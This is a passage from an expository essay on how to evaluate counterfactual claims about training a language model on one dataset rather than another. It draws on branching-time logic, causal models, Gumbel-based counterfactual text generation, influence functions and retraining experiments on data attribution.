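The first condition means that the history assigned to a moment passes through that moment. The second is McKim and Davis's condition, under which the assigned future stays the same as long as events follow it. Thomason and Gupta also require the function to be normal at the moment where someone evaluates a sentence. This means that the histories assigned to all earlier moments pass through that moment, so whatever is happening now was always going to happen.

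After the developer has picked A, normality requires the function to assign the fork a history through A, but does not determine what the function assigns to mB. If C(mB) is one of the seven refusing histories, "had we trained on B, the model would have refused" is true relative to that function, and otherwise false. Exactly one of B > R and B > C is true, so counterfactual excluded middle holds.

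Braüner (2023), in *The true futures*, compares several semantics to see how the futures of unrealised moments affect the logic. He proves that a simplified version of Thomason and Gupta's theory, without their counterfactual conditional, has exactly the same valid sentences as Prior's Ockhamist semantics. The futures of unrealised moments make a difference to the logic only when the counterfactual conditional is included.

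Braüner also develops a semantics, first published with colleagues in 1998, in which these futures matter even without a special conditional. His example uses two coins, but it carries over directly to training:

- The developer will choose A. The developer could choose B, though, and then the model will refuse, although it could comply.
- The developer will choose A. The developer could choose B, though, and then the model will comply, although it could refuse.

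In Prior's semantics, both statements are true before the choice if the developer is in fact going to choose A, since some B histories end in compliance and others in refusal. In Braüner's, only one of them is true, depending on the future assigned to mB. He considers this an advantage, because the two statements seem to make different predictions about B. He proves that every sentence valid in his semantics is also valid in Prior's, but not the reverse. For example, only Prior's validates the principle that if something is going to be possible later, it is possible now. If C(mB) ends in refusal, compliance after training on B is possible at mB but was not possible, in Braüner's sense, at the fork. He accepts this because he takes "possible" to concern only what might happen at the present step, but he knows that many logicians consider the principle valid.

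It is harder to say what could make C(mB) one history rather than another. The ten histories share everything up to mB, including the weights, the data and the laws of nature, so nothing physical at that moment favours any of them. Some philosophers accept facts about what would have happened that rest on nothing further, sometimes called counterfacts. Molinist theologians use similar facts to reconcile God's foreknowledge with human freedom. Such a fact can also remain unsettled for ever. Braüner gives a reviewer's example in which it is settled that someone will not study law, and true but not settled that they would become rich if they did. Similarly, once the A run is over, it is settled that the developer did not train on B, but B > R could be true without being settled. A forecaster could only estimate that it has a 70% chance of being true.

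### Chance in place of a hidden future

A claim about chance avoids the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers analyse "had A been so, the chance of C would have been x" as true if the chance of C given A was x shortly before it was settled that A was false. "Shortly before" is vague, which is a serious difficulty for some counterfactuals, but for a training choice it can mean the fork. "Had we trained on B, the chance of refusal would have been 70%" is then true.

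Plain counterfactuals, which do not mention chance, still need a rule. Alan Hájek requires a chance of 1. He accepts that most ordinary counterfactuals are then false, including "if I were in my office, I would breathe normally", since quantum mechanics gives a minute chance that all the air would leave the room. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, sets a lower bar:

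B > R is true if and only if the conditional chance of R given B is very high

Leitgeb wants "if the match were struck, it would light" to be true despite rare exceptions, which may arise because the world is chancy or because the first half of the sentence is too imprecise to exclude unusual cases. "Had we trained on B" is imprecise in this way because it leaves the seed unspecified. On any reasonable reading, 70% is not very high, so B > R is false, and so is B > C at 30%. If 999 in every 1,000 B histories ended in refusal, B > R would be true for Leitgeb and false for Lewis and Hájek.

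The lower bar causes a problem when someone combines claims. Suppose "very high" means at least 95%, and a model trained on B would have a 97% chance of refusing each of twenty requests, independently. "It would have refused" is true of each request, but "it would have refused them all" is false, because the chance of that is only about 54%. Under Leitgeb's truth condition, a conditional can also be true when the actual outcome goes against it. For example, it can be true if the developer did train on B and the model complied, as long as the chance of refusal was 99.9%. That might suit a forecaster who made a good forecast and was unlucky, but it means that a single run can't refute a conditional forecast.

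Adams denied that conditionals are true or false and relied on probability alone. For him, the degree to which someone may assert a counterfactual is the probability they gave its second half, supposing the first, before they learned that the first was false. Someone who knew the tree at the fork would give B > R a probability of 0.7, and that number would not describe any further fact. This fits how people answer simple questions. Most people, asked how likely it is that a fair coin that nobody flipped would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, will say 50%. On Lewis's theory, someone who knows that the coin is fair should be certain that "it would have landed heads" is false, which makes the 50% answer hard to explain.

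Adams's theory has difficulty with conditionals inside longer sentences. Linguists usually explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which the sentence and its clauses are true. "Either the model would have refused had we trained on B, or the audit was wrong" makes sense, but if Adams is right, its first half has no truth conditions. Several philosophers have tried to extend his theory to cover such sentences.

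Leitgeb argues that both approaches are partly right, because a counterfactual comes with two degrees of belief. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that training on B leads to refusal 99% of the time or 20% of the time. On the supposition that the developer trains on B, the forecaster should be 59.5% confident of a refusal, which is the average of the two rates. But the forecaster should be only 50% confident that B > R is true, since it is true only if the rate is 99%. The two numbers must match if the world is deterministic, but can differ otherwise.

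A developer choosing a dataset needs the first of these numbers, because it is the chance of getting a model that refuses. Philosophers have also tried to base theories of choice directly on the probabilities of conditionals. Cantwell (2012) argues in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory* that a generalised version of Stalnaker's semantics on a branching structure is well suited to this.

### The verdicts compared

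The table shows how each account treats the claim "had we trained on B, the model would have refused", first with the example's figures and then with a much more reliable dataset.

| Account | Seven B histories in ten end in refusal | 999 in 1,000 end in refusal | Is "(B > R) or (B > C)" always true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis: all the closest histories | False | False | No |
| Stalnaker, surveying every selection | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | Yes |
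| Chronicle function | True if the future assigned to mB ends in refusal, otherwise false | The same | Yes |
| Hájek: chance of 1 | False | False | No |
| Very high conditional chance | False | True | No |
| Adams: probability without truth | No truth value, probability 0.7 | No truth value, probability 0.999 | Does not apply |

In the original example, only the chronicle function could make the colleague's claim true, and it does so through a fact that nobody could observe. On the other accounts, the claim is false or has no truth value, even though the evidence about B that prompted it may have been excellent. The colleague would do better to say that B would have had a 70% chance of producing a refusal and that A had only a 10% chance. People who reject the original claim can still accept this one, and it is enough to show that A was the worse choice.

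The disagreement also depends on the result of B being undetermined when the choice was made. If the seed was already in a configuration file and the hardware was deterministic, every history in which B is chosen ends the same way, barring interference, and every account that gives counterfactuals truth values gives the same answer.

### Before the choice and after it

Before the developer chose, the colleague might have said, "If we train on B, the model will refuse." Normally, this claim is true if the later counterfactual is true, and false if it is false. *What if, and when?* (Rumberg and Lauer, 2023) gives a theory of conditionals like the earlier one. In its semantics, a sentence is true or false relative to a moment and a series of transitions, each a step from a branching point into one of its branches. When someone speaks, the series covers only the past. An "if" clause extends it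 into the future, just far enough to make the clause true. For the whole conditional to be true, the rest of the sentence must then hold however events continue from there.

When someone at the fork says "if we train on B, the model refuses", the if-clause adds the single step from the fork to mB. Three of the ten continuations from mB end in compliance, so the conditional is false. Lewis's verdict on the later counterfactual is the same, because every history through mB counts in both theories. Rumberg and Lauer leave "will" largely aside, but they suggest that it may restrict attention to the normal futures. That would make "it will refuse" easier to satisfy, although compliance in three runs out of ten is hardly abnormal.

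Their theory doesn't cover the "had" form, so something else has to connect the two. Kaufmann (2025) compares three English forms, using the example of a runner and next spring's Boston Marathon: "if John runs, he will win", "if John ran, he would win" and "if John had run, he would have won". Kaufmann and Kaufmann (2026) observe that a speaker can use the second form but not the third while there is still a slight chance that John will run. "Had we trained on B" is therefore the natural form once the developer has rejected B.

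Some linguists take the past tense in these sentences literally. Kaufmann and Kaufmann describe a theory of this type by Ippolito, set in branching time. If "had" refers to a past time when B was still possible, the earlier and later conditionals concern the same branches, which would explain why they agree. Others think the tense only marks the sentence as hypothetical. Mackay (2019) notes that "had" ordinarily places an event before some other past time, but doesn't obviously do so in "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy". Forecasters don't need to wait for this dispute to end, because the rule of returning to the last fork connects the two conditionals whatever the grammar of "had" turns out to be.

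A forecast about a training option can disagree with a later claim about what that option would have done if something relevant changes in between. Suppose a forecaster says, "if we train on B, it will probably refuse," and a colleague damages B before the team makes its choice. The forecast may have been good at the time, but "had we trained on B, it would probably have refused" is a bad claim the next day. To compare the two fairly, an evaluator has to check that nothing relevant changed between the forecast and the choice.

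Events after the fork can also cause disagreement, and for these the rule itself is in doubt. In Sidney Morgenbesser's example, someone turns down a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Almost everyone agrees they would have won if they had taken the bet. But the toss came after the fork, so the coin could have landed either way on the branch where they bet. People evidently hold the toss fixed because the bet had no influence on it. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases.

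Similarly, in training, suppose the program drew seed 17 after the developer picked A, and the draw did not depend on the choice of dataset. The colleague could then claim that B would also have run with seed 17. If a B run with that seed is certain to end in refusal, the probability of refusal under B would rise from 70% before the choice to 100% after it, even though nobody had learned anything new about B in general. Whether the colleague may reason like this depends on which events influence which, and the tree doesn't contain that information.

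## Which randomness to hold fixed in a causal model of training

The colleague may keep seed 17 when imagining a run on B if choosing B would not have affected the draw. Structural causal models represent this kind of dependence. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop them, used them to define counterfactuals. With such a model, the colleague can clearly determine whether to keep seed 17. But "had we trained on B, would the model have refused?" can mean at least three different questions, and keeping the seed answers only one of them.

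### A causal model of one run

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the parts of a structural causal model. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has a function that computes its value from other variables. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness enters through the exogenous variables. Training from the checkpoint onward fits into two equations:

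weights = g(data, seed)

behaviour = h(weights, sampling noise)

Here g stands for the rest of the training procedure and h for the way the finished model produces an answer. The seed and the sampling noise are separate exogenous variables. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares small agents trained on grid maps, likewise distinguishes differences between training seeds from differences between repeated runs of the same weights on the same map. In the running example the temperature is zero, so the sampling noise has no effect.

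The data variable also has an equation, because developers choose datasets for reasons. The intervention do(data = B) replaces that equation with "data = B" and leaves every other equation and every exogenous variable unchanged. This differs from observing that someone trained on B. If developers usually picked B for checkpoints that already refused a lot, models trained on B would refuse often partly because their starting checkpoints did. Under do(data = B), the dataset no longer depends on the developers' reasons, so the checkpoint stays the same. A forecast published before the choice also stays the same, in line with the earlier ban on backtracking.

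The seed doesn't depend on the data in either equation, so do(data = B) leaves it at 17. In Pearl's theory, the colleague may therefore hold the seed fixed, just as the person who turned down the bet may hold fixed that the coin landed heads.

### Inferring the noise, intervening, recomputing

Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps: infer the exogenous variables from what happened, intervene, and recompute the outcome. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) defines the result as the altered model's output distribution when the noise follows its posterior given the observed facts. If the training log records the seed, the first step is trivial. Without the log, the finished model's behaviour still provides some evidence about the seed.

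Suppose the program draws a number from 11 to 20, each equally likely. One of these seeds leads to refusal on A and seven lead to refusal on B, but the example's figures leave open how the two groups overlap. Here are two possibilities:

| Seed | Trained on A | Trained on B, if the groups overlap | Trained on B, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| 12 to 17 | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
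| 18 | Complies | Complies | Refuses |
| 19 and 20 | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The developer trained on A and the model complied, which rules out seed 11 and leaves nine seeds. The probability of the counterfactual now depends only on whether seed 11 leads to refusal on B. If it does, the groups overlap and six of the remaining nine seeds lead to refusal on B, so the probability is 66.7%. If it doesn't, seven of the nine do, and the probability is 77.8%.

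Running each dataset many times with fresh seeds would not show which column is right, because both columns have the model refusing in seven of ten B runs. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that, in general, two causal models can give the same predictions for every intervention but different ones for counterfactuals. This is a lasting obstacle in medicine, because a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. But a developer with deterministic hardware can run B with each seed and fill in the table.

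### Same seed, fresh seed, average

Someone who asks whether the model would have refused may want to hold the seed of the actual run fixed, in which case the answer is yes or no. For seed 17 it is yes in both columns, for seed 19 it is no, and for seed 18 it depends on the overlap.

They may instead be asking what would happen if the developer went back to the checkpoint and trained on B with a fresh seed. That run has a 70% chance of ending in refusal, whatever the A run did, and the answer is again yes or no. Or they may want the average over seeds, which is 70%. If the fresh seed turns out to be 19, the new model complies. The correct answer is then no for the fresh seed, but still yes for the same seed and 70% for the average.

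Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, draw this distinction for data attribution, which tries to predict how a change in the training data would change a model. Earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom want to predict how one specific model would have behaved. They divide the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ about an outcome f into two parts:

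E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better prediction can shrink the first part of the error. The second part comes from the randomness of training, and no knowledge of the data will remove it. If a refusal counts as 1 and compliance as 0, the best prediction for a fresh run on B is 0.7, which leaves an average squared error of 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21. If the seed stays the same and nothing else is random, the second part is zero, because the run can end in only one way.

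They also point out that a method that is accurate for every seed also gives the correct average. The reverse does not hold, since both columns in the table average 70% but disagree about seeds 11 and 18. If the groups overlap, switching from A to B gains a refusal on six seeds and loses none. If they don't, it gains seven and loses one. B's advantage is 60 percentage points either way, so a developer deciding what to do next has little use for this detail, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether training on A caused one particular model's behavior.

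### When the same seed selects different examples

The table uses "seed 17" as if it meant the same thing for both datasets. A seed only determines a sequence of random numbers. The program uses them in order, so which number it uses for a given step depends on how many it has already used.

Buffalo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of a simulated epidemic, one of which includes a placebo vaccine. For each vaccinated person, the program draws an extra random number to check whether the vaccine worked. The vaccine never works, so the two versions should match. But each extra draw shifts the sequence of random numbers, so later infections and recoveries receive different ones. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) warns that one unmatched draw can change every random event after it.

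The same thing happens in training if A has 10,000 examples and B has 12,000. Shuffling B generally takes more draws, so the random numbers the program draws afterwards will be different. Making the datasets the same size doesn't solve the problem, because a shuffle selects examples by their position in the file. If someone sorts B's file alphabetically before the run, seed 17 will put the examples in a different order and may produce a different model. The question of what B would produce with the same seed therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the file order, which the colleague wasn't asking about.

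Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event that uses it, so that extra draws elsewhere have no effect on it. Someone still has to decide which events count as the same in both scenarios, and they stress that no program can make this decision. In their example, a patient has a clinic appointment with an infectious health worker in one scenario and with a different, equally infectious worker in the other. The random number can be tied to the appointment, in which case the patient has the same luck in both scenarios, or to the patient and worker as a pair, in which case it changes with the worker. Both choices are coherent, but they suit different questions.

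A training program could assign its random numbers to positions, so that the 500th place in a run on dataset A shares a number with the 500th place in a run on dataset B. Or it could assign one to each example and train in the order of those numbers. If B is A with 200 refusals added, the second method keeps the shared examples in the same relative order. If A and B share no examples, the method has nothing to match, and only the averages remain comparable. Removing examples is easier because the program can give each one a weight of zero, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, so that it keeps its place in the order but adds nothing to the update.

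Even carefully matching the randomness may preserve little of the original run. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained pairs of randomly initialized image classifiers from the same seed, but changed a single weight in one of them by 0.1%. After long training, the pairs disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with different seeds. Changing only the first batch had a similar effect. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks far more stable, so reusing a seed may preserve more of the original run when the training choice is made at a late checkpoint.

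Reusing seeds can also have a statistical benefit. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports that shared seeds make comparisons more precise when outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated. In the table, the difference between a B run and an A run has a variance (a measure of spread) of 0.30 if the seeds are independent. With shared seeds, the variance falls to 0.24 if the groups overlap but rises to 0.44 if they don't. A developer can share seeds for this reason without believing that seed 17 is "the same" in any deeper sense.

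### Beckers's case against keeping the noise

Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual for generated text should keep the original noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) argue that it should in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. In their example, a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. They change "blue" to "purple" and let the model finish the answer with the original noise, and it mentions the colour of lavender. With new noise, it thanks the user for asking instead. They note that reusing the seed would not be enough, because the altered text already contains part of the answer and the random draws would no longer line up with the same positions in it.

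Their method relies on a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token t, the program draws a number u(t) from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and then selects

the token t with the largest value of log p(t) + u(t)

where p(t) is the token's probability. Tokens still come up as often as they should, and the program can reuse the same numbers after someone changes the probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues use the same construction but infer the numbers from the finished text.

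The construction guarantees counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the observed one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the observed token's. Suppose "yes" had a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the program picked "yes". If a different prompt would have raised "yes" to 70%, the counterfactual answer has to be "yes", whereas a new draw would give "no" 30% of the time.

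Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, prefers the new draw. He published a revised version of the paper in 2026. On what he calls the simple semantics, anyone who wants to know what a model would have written for another prompt can just give it that prompt:

P\*(y\* | x, y, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

Here x and y are the actual prompt and output, x\* is the other prompt, y\* is a possible output for it, and P\* is the probability of the counterfactual. The actual output y does not affect P\*. Beckers derives this by treating each token as a chance event with no hidden noise behind it. His general theory, in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), holds an actual result fixed when its causes keep their actual values and leaves it open otherwise. Every output token depends on the whole prompt, so none are held fixed when the prompt changes.

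Beckers argues against including the real random-number generator in the model, even though computers are deterministic. He gives the example of a program that uses the time of execution as its seed. With the generator included, asking what the most likely output would have been for another prompt would have an entirely different answer from asking the same thing with "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday" added, though nobody who asks the first question cares about the day. He concludes that the generator is an implementation detail, which people normally ignore when they describe what a probabilistic program does.

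He also shows that a model's probabilities alone do not determine the hidden noise. In one example, two deterministic models give the same probabilities for every prompt, but a certain counterfactual has probability 1 in one and 0 in the other. Stability narrows the options, and he considers it a bias that suits some purposes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes one such purpose, which is to generate a version of a student's writing that would get a different score but still resembles the original. The bias hinders someone looking for a small prompt change that produces a very different answer. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that the Gumbel method always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced.

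Beckers can impose stability in his own framework by excluding the outcomes that violate it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. He objects that the Gumbel construction does more than this. In an example with three outcomes, stability excludes none of them, but the construction still changes probabilities of 40% and 60% to 35% and 65%.

The choice between A and B suggests that the Gumbel construction's extra adjustment, which Beckers objects to, keeps the counterfactuals consistent with B's real refusal rate of 70%. B makes refusal more likely than A does, so under stability a seed that leads to refusal on A must also lead to refusal on B. If the A run ended in refusal, both the Gumbel construction and Beckers's version therefore give refusal on B a probability of 100%. If the A run ended in compliance, the Gumbel construction gives 66.7%, while Beckers's version gives 70% because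 stability excludes nothing in this case. Averaged over the possible A runs, the Gumbel answers come to 70% and those from Beckers's version come to 73%. Beckers's simple semantics also matches B's real rate, because it gives 70% in every case.

### From generated text to training

Beckers's argument concerns prompts and outputs, and he leaves counterfactuals about a model's parameters to future work. His argument carries over most easily to a choice between two whole datasets. If the weights are a chance result of the data, changing the data means drawing them again, and the probability of refusal under B is 70% whatever happened in the run on A. The point about Tuesday and Wednesday also applies. The program's drawing 17 rather than 19 is no evidence about which dataset is better, so a developer comparing datasets should use the average.

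But developers can set training seeds and usually record them, unlike the sampling noise in most text generation. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) objects to noise variables that stand for nothing in the world, but he accepts Pearl's method when the variables are real. A seed in a configuration file meets that condition. If the causal model of training includes the seed, Beckers's theory keeps it at 17, and with deterministic hardware he and Pearl give the same answer. They disagree about randomness that nobody records or controls, such as rounding on parallel processors. Pearl's approach assumes that a hidden fact settles how the run on B would have gone, while Beckers allows that the model might have refused and might have complied. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) suggests that his counterfactuals may be close to Lewis's,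 because he evaluates them at worlds that differ from the actual one only in making the "if" clause true.

Training also differs from text generation in that each update depends only on the current state of the model and optimizer and on the next batch, whereas every new token depends on the whole prompt. Beckers warns that the simple semantics can fail for processes like training. In the earlier case, an error sets the learning rate to zero, so A and B lead to the same weights. Suppose the developer tests the model at a temperature of 0.7 and it complies. Under the simple semantics, we would draw a new answer for B. Under Beckers's general theory, the model would still comply, because the weights and the request are unchanged. That seems right, since the dataset made no difference to the model.

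The best reason to keep the seed is to learn about one particular model. Suppose a company has released the model trained on A, the model helps someone with the harmful request, and an investigator wants to know whether 200 suspicious examples in A were responsible. An average over seeds mostly describes models that nobody released. The investigator can instead give those examples a weight of zero and rerun the training with everything else the same. If the model now refuses, the examples made a difference to it. But in a run as sensitive as Jordan's, removing almost any 200 examples might have done the same, so the investigator should also try removing others at random.

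## Retraining as a test of the counterfactual

An investigator can rerun training on A without 200 suspicious examples to test what would have happened if the original run had left them out. The rerun is evidence about this only if the outcome depends on things the investigator can restore, such as the checkpoint, the code and the rest of the data. That is usually a fair assumption for a training program, though it needs more care when the model generates some of its own later data.

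Researchers carry out the alternative training in two main ways. Some retrain the model from scratch without part of the data. Others fork the training by copying a checkpoint and continuing to train the copies with different data, different seeds or a small perturbation to one of them.

### Leaving out one example

The simplest experiment removes a single example. Write D for the training set, z for one example in it, θ(D) for the weights that training on D produces, and m for whatever the researcher measures in the finished model, such as its probability of refusing a request. The influence of z is

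Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

If the model refuses with probability 0.80 after training on the full dataset D and 0.75 after training without example z, the influence of z is 0.05. Researchers call this method leave-one-out retraining. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) defines a similar quantity for a group of examples and requires that the model trained without the group come from the same training procedure as the original.

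The definition treats θ(D) as a single result, but training on the same data can give different results. Unless both runs share a seed and the hardware is deterministic, the difference between the two terms reflects random variation as well as the effect of z. Scoring every example in a set of 12,000 takes 12,000 extra runs, and searching for the most influential group of 200 would take far more than anyone could carry out.

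### The influence-function shortcut

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The idea is to fade the example out gradually. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on z, N the number of examples and J(θ) the average loss over all of them. Now subtract a little of the loss on z:

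Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε · L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 every example counts in full. At ε = 1/N the loss on z cancels out of the average, which has the same effect as deleting z. Let θ(ε) be the weights that make Q as low as possible. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H · θ′(0) = ∇L(z, θ\*)

Here θ\* stands for the original trained weights and θ′(0) for the rate at which they begin to move as z fades. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The last step is to solve for θ′(0) and follow that rate in a straight line to ε = 1/N:

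θ(1/N) ≈ θ\* + (1/N) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

The weights shift toward a higher loss on z, and they shift furthest in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of m gives the predicted change in m.

A model with one weight shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose the model outputs a single number, and its loss on each of ten examples is half the squared error. Training sets the output to the average of the ten values, say 5. If one of the values is 14, the formula predicts that retraining without it would give 5 + (5 − 14)/10 = 4.1. Retraining would actually give 4, the average of the other nine.

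Koh and Liang presented the method as a measure of local changes and left larger ones, such as removing all the patients from one hospital, as an open question. Researchers usually score a group by adding up the scores of its members. Tailor and colleagues object that this ignores interactions between examples, so near-duplicates are counted several times. Choosing between A and B may mean replacing every example at once, which is far from a local change.

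### What influence functions estimate in practice

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, but neither is normally true of a neural network. In 2020 Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates for neural networks with the results of retraining, found that the two often disagreed, and called the estimates fragile. Many researchers relied on indirect tests instead of retraining, such as whether influence scores could pick out deliberately corrupted examples.

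Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why the estimates and retraining disagreed. They trained models ranging from logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to a small language model. They then retrained each model 20 times, leaving out a different random training example each time, and divided the gap between the estimates and the retraining results into five parts.

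Two parts were errors of calculation. One comes from the straight-line approximation, and the other from the shortcuts that researchers use because inverting H exactly is infeasible for a large network. Both were small. Most of the gap came from three differences between the formula and retraining:

- Retraining starts from the initial weights and may settle in a different low point of the loss, whereas the formula describes a shift away from the trained weights.
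- Practitioners add a damping term to make H invertible, and this acts as a penalty on moving far from the trained weights.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Training further without z then changes the model partly because it is further training.

For logistic regression, which meets the assumptions, all five parts were small.

Influence functions came much closer to a quantity that Bae and colleagues called the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, start from the trained weights θs and find the θ that minimises

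(1/N) · Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θs, xᵢ)) − ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θs‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs f on the training inputs xᵢ, as measured by D, a measure of difference derived from the loss. The second favours a higher loss on z. The third penalises movement of the weights, with λ setting the strength. At ε = 1/N, the result is the finished model adjusted to undo its fit to z while otherwise changing as little as possible.

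The table shows how well influence functions predicted the change in test loss for five networks that classify handwritten digits. Each number is a correlation, so 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
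| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions per network the individual correlations are rough, but the last column is clearly different from the other two.

Leave-one-out retraining goes back to a fork in the tree before the run and follows a branch where z was never in the data. The proximal Bregman response function continues from the end of the actual run, so it doesn't correspond to retraining with the same seed, retraining with a fresh one or averaging over seeds. Bae and colleagues argue that it still serves many of the purposes of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, and they propose it as an alternative standard for judging the estimates. That seems right for someone cleaning a dataset. But the investigator wants to know whether the 200 examples made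 the released model comply, and an estimate could match the new standard perfectly and still be wrong about that.

### From one model to a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain the failed comparisons differently, arguing that leave-one-out retraining "is not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of models, while two runs on identical data can differ considerably, so comparing single runs mostly measures chance. Suppose removing one example from B lowers the refusal rate from 70% to 69%. A researcher would need about 33,000 runs with the example and 33,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level.

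Their alternative, distributional attribution, predicts the whole distribution of outputs over runs. The influence of z is the difference between the distributions with and without it, which can be measured by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice of measure can change which example counts as most influential. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point moved the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing its neighbour moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. The neighbour was therefore more influential when measured by Wasserstein distance. With images of handwritten digits, the method identified training examples whose removal should reduce the variance and barely change the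 mean, and retraining confirmed this.

When a developer measures a single yes-or-no answer, two datasets with the same average refusal rate p must also have the same variance, p(1 − p). When the developer measures behaviour over many requests, the variances can differ. For example, one dataset might always produce models that refuse 70 of 100 harmful requests, while another might produce models that refuse all 100 in seven training runs out of ten and none in the other three. Both datasets average 70 refusals, but only the second carries a 30% risk of producing a model that refuses none of the requests.

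Influence functions reappear in this framework without the assumption of a single lowest point. The argument begins with unrolled differentiation, which keeps a run's randomness fixed and tracks how its weights would respond, update by update, if z counted slightly less. Write r(t) for that response after t updates. Ignoring the variation between batches, it changes by

r(t+1) = r(t) − η · (H(t) · r(t) − ∇L(z, θ(t)))

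The response stops changing when H · r = ∇L, and solving for r gives the influence function again. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the response converges to this value, apart from a possible component along directions in which the loss is flat. If the loss has many local minima, the formula describes how the one this run reached would shift. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink in a suitable way and the run to settle quickly enough into a local minimum. If the run ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, the response should grow without limit.

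This lets researchers approximate the distribution without z using little compute. They train several models on all the data and shift each one by its own influence estimate. In a test on predicting concrete strength, influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. However, the experiments used small networks, and the method still needs several finished models. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, consider averaging over many runs impractical for language models because it takes too much compute, and warn that estimates from a single run can reflect training noise rather than the effect of an example.

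### Editing the data and resuming from a checkpoint

Nadkarni and colleagues retrained two OLMo 2 language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, whose developers had published the data and checkpoints. They limited the computation needed by repeating only short stretches of pre-training. In the first study, they selected facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France. They then returned to the previous checkpoint, edited the documents that came next, and retrained for 500 updates on the smaller model or 150 on the larger.

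Removed documents have to be replaced with something, which the phrase "had the model not read them" leaves unspecified. The researchers used unrelated documents from the next stretch of training. When they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", accuracy on the selected facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half removed the learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, which is good evidence that the edits affected the selected facts specifically and did not simply damage the model.

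Two further studies used the same method. In one, swapping the gender of pronouns in documents about stereotyped professions reduced the models' gender bias. In the other, researchers used a keyword search to find the 1,000 documents most relevant to each of a set of science questions. Replacing these documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 25%.

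In the question-answering study, the researchers selected only questions that the original models had answered correctly. Models retrained on the same unedited documents in the same order answered only 78% to 90% of them correctly. The researchers attribute the differences between identical reruns to hardware noise. Facts that a model has barely learned are presumably the easiest to lose. Comparing an edited rerun with the original model would therefore have exaggerated the effect of the edit, so the researchers compared it with the unedited reruns.

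These experiments hold the starting state and data order fixed but cannot control hardware noise. They estimate an average over that noise from three or five runs per condition. They also cover only brief periods early in pre-training, so they don't show whether an edit would still make a difference in the finished model.

### How much forked runs diverge

Kwok and colleagues trained two copies of a model with everything held fixed except one small disturbance, so their experiment tests the same-seed reading directly. They measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, and they call this rise a barrier. If there is no barrier, the copies have settled in the same low-loss region.

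For a small image classifier, disturbances of 0.01% early in training led to large barriers. The same disturbances had much less effect when the researchers applied them 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only a disturbance a tenth the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. Larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate also made training more stable, but no setting removed the early sensitivity.

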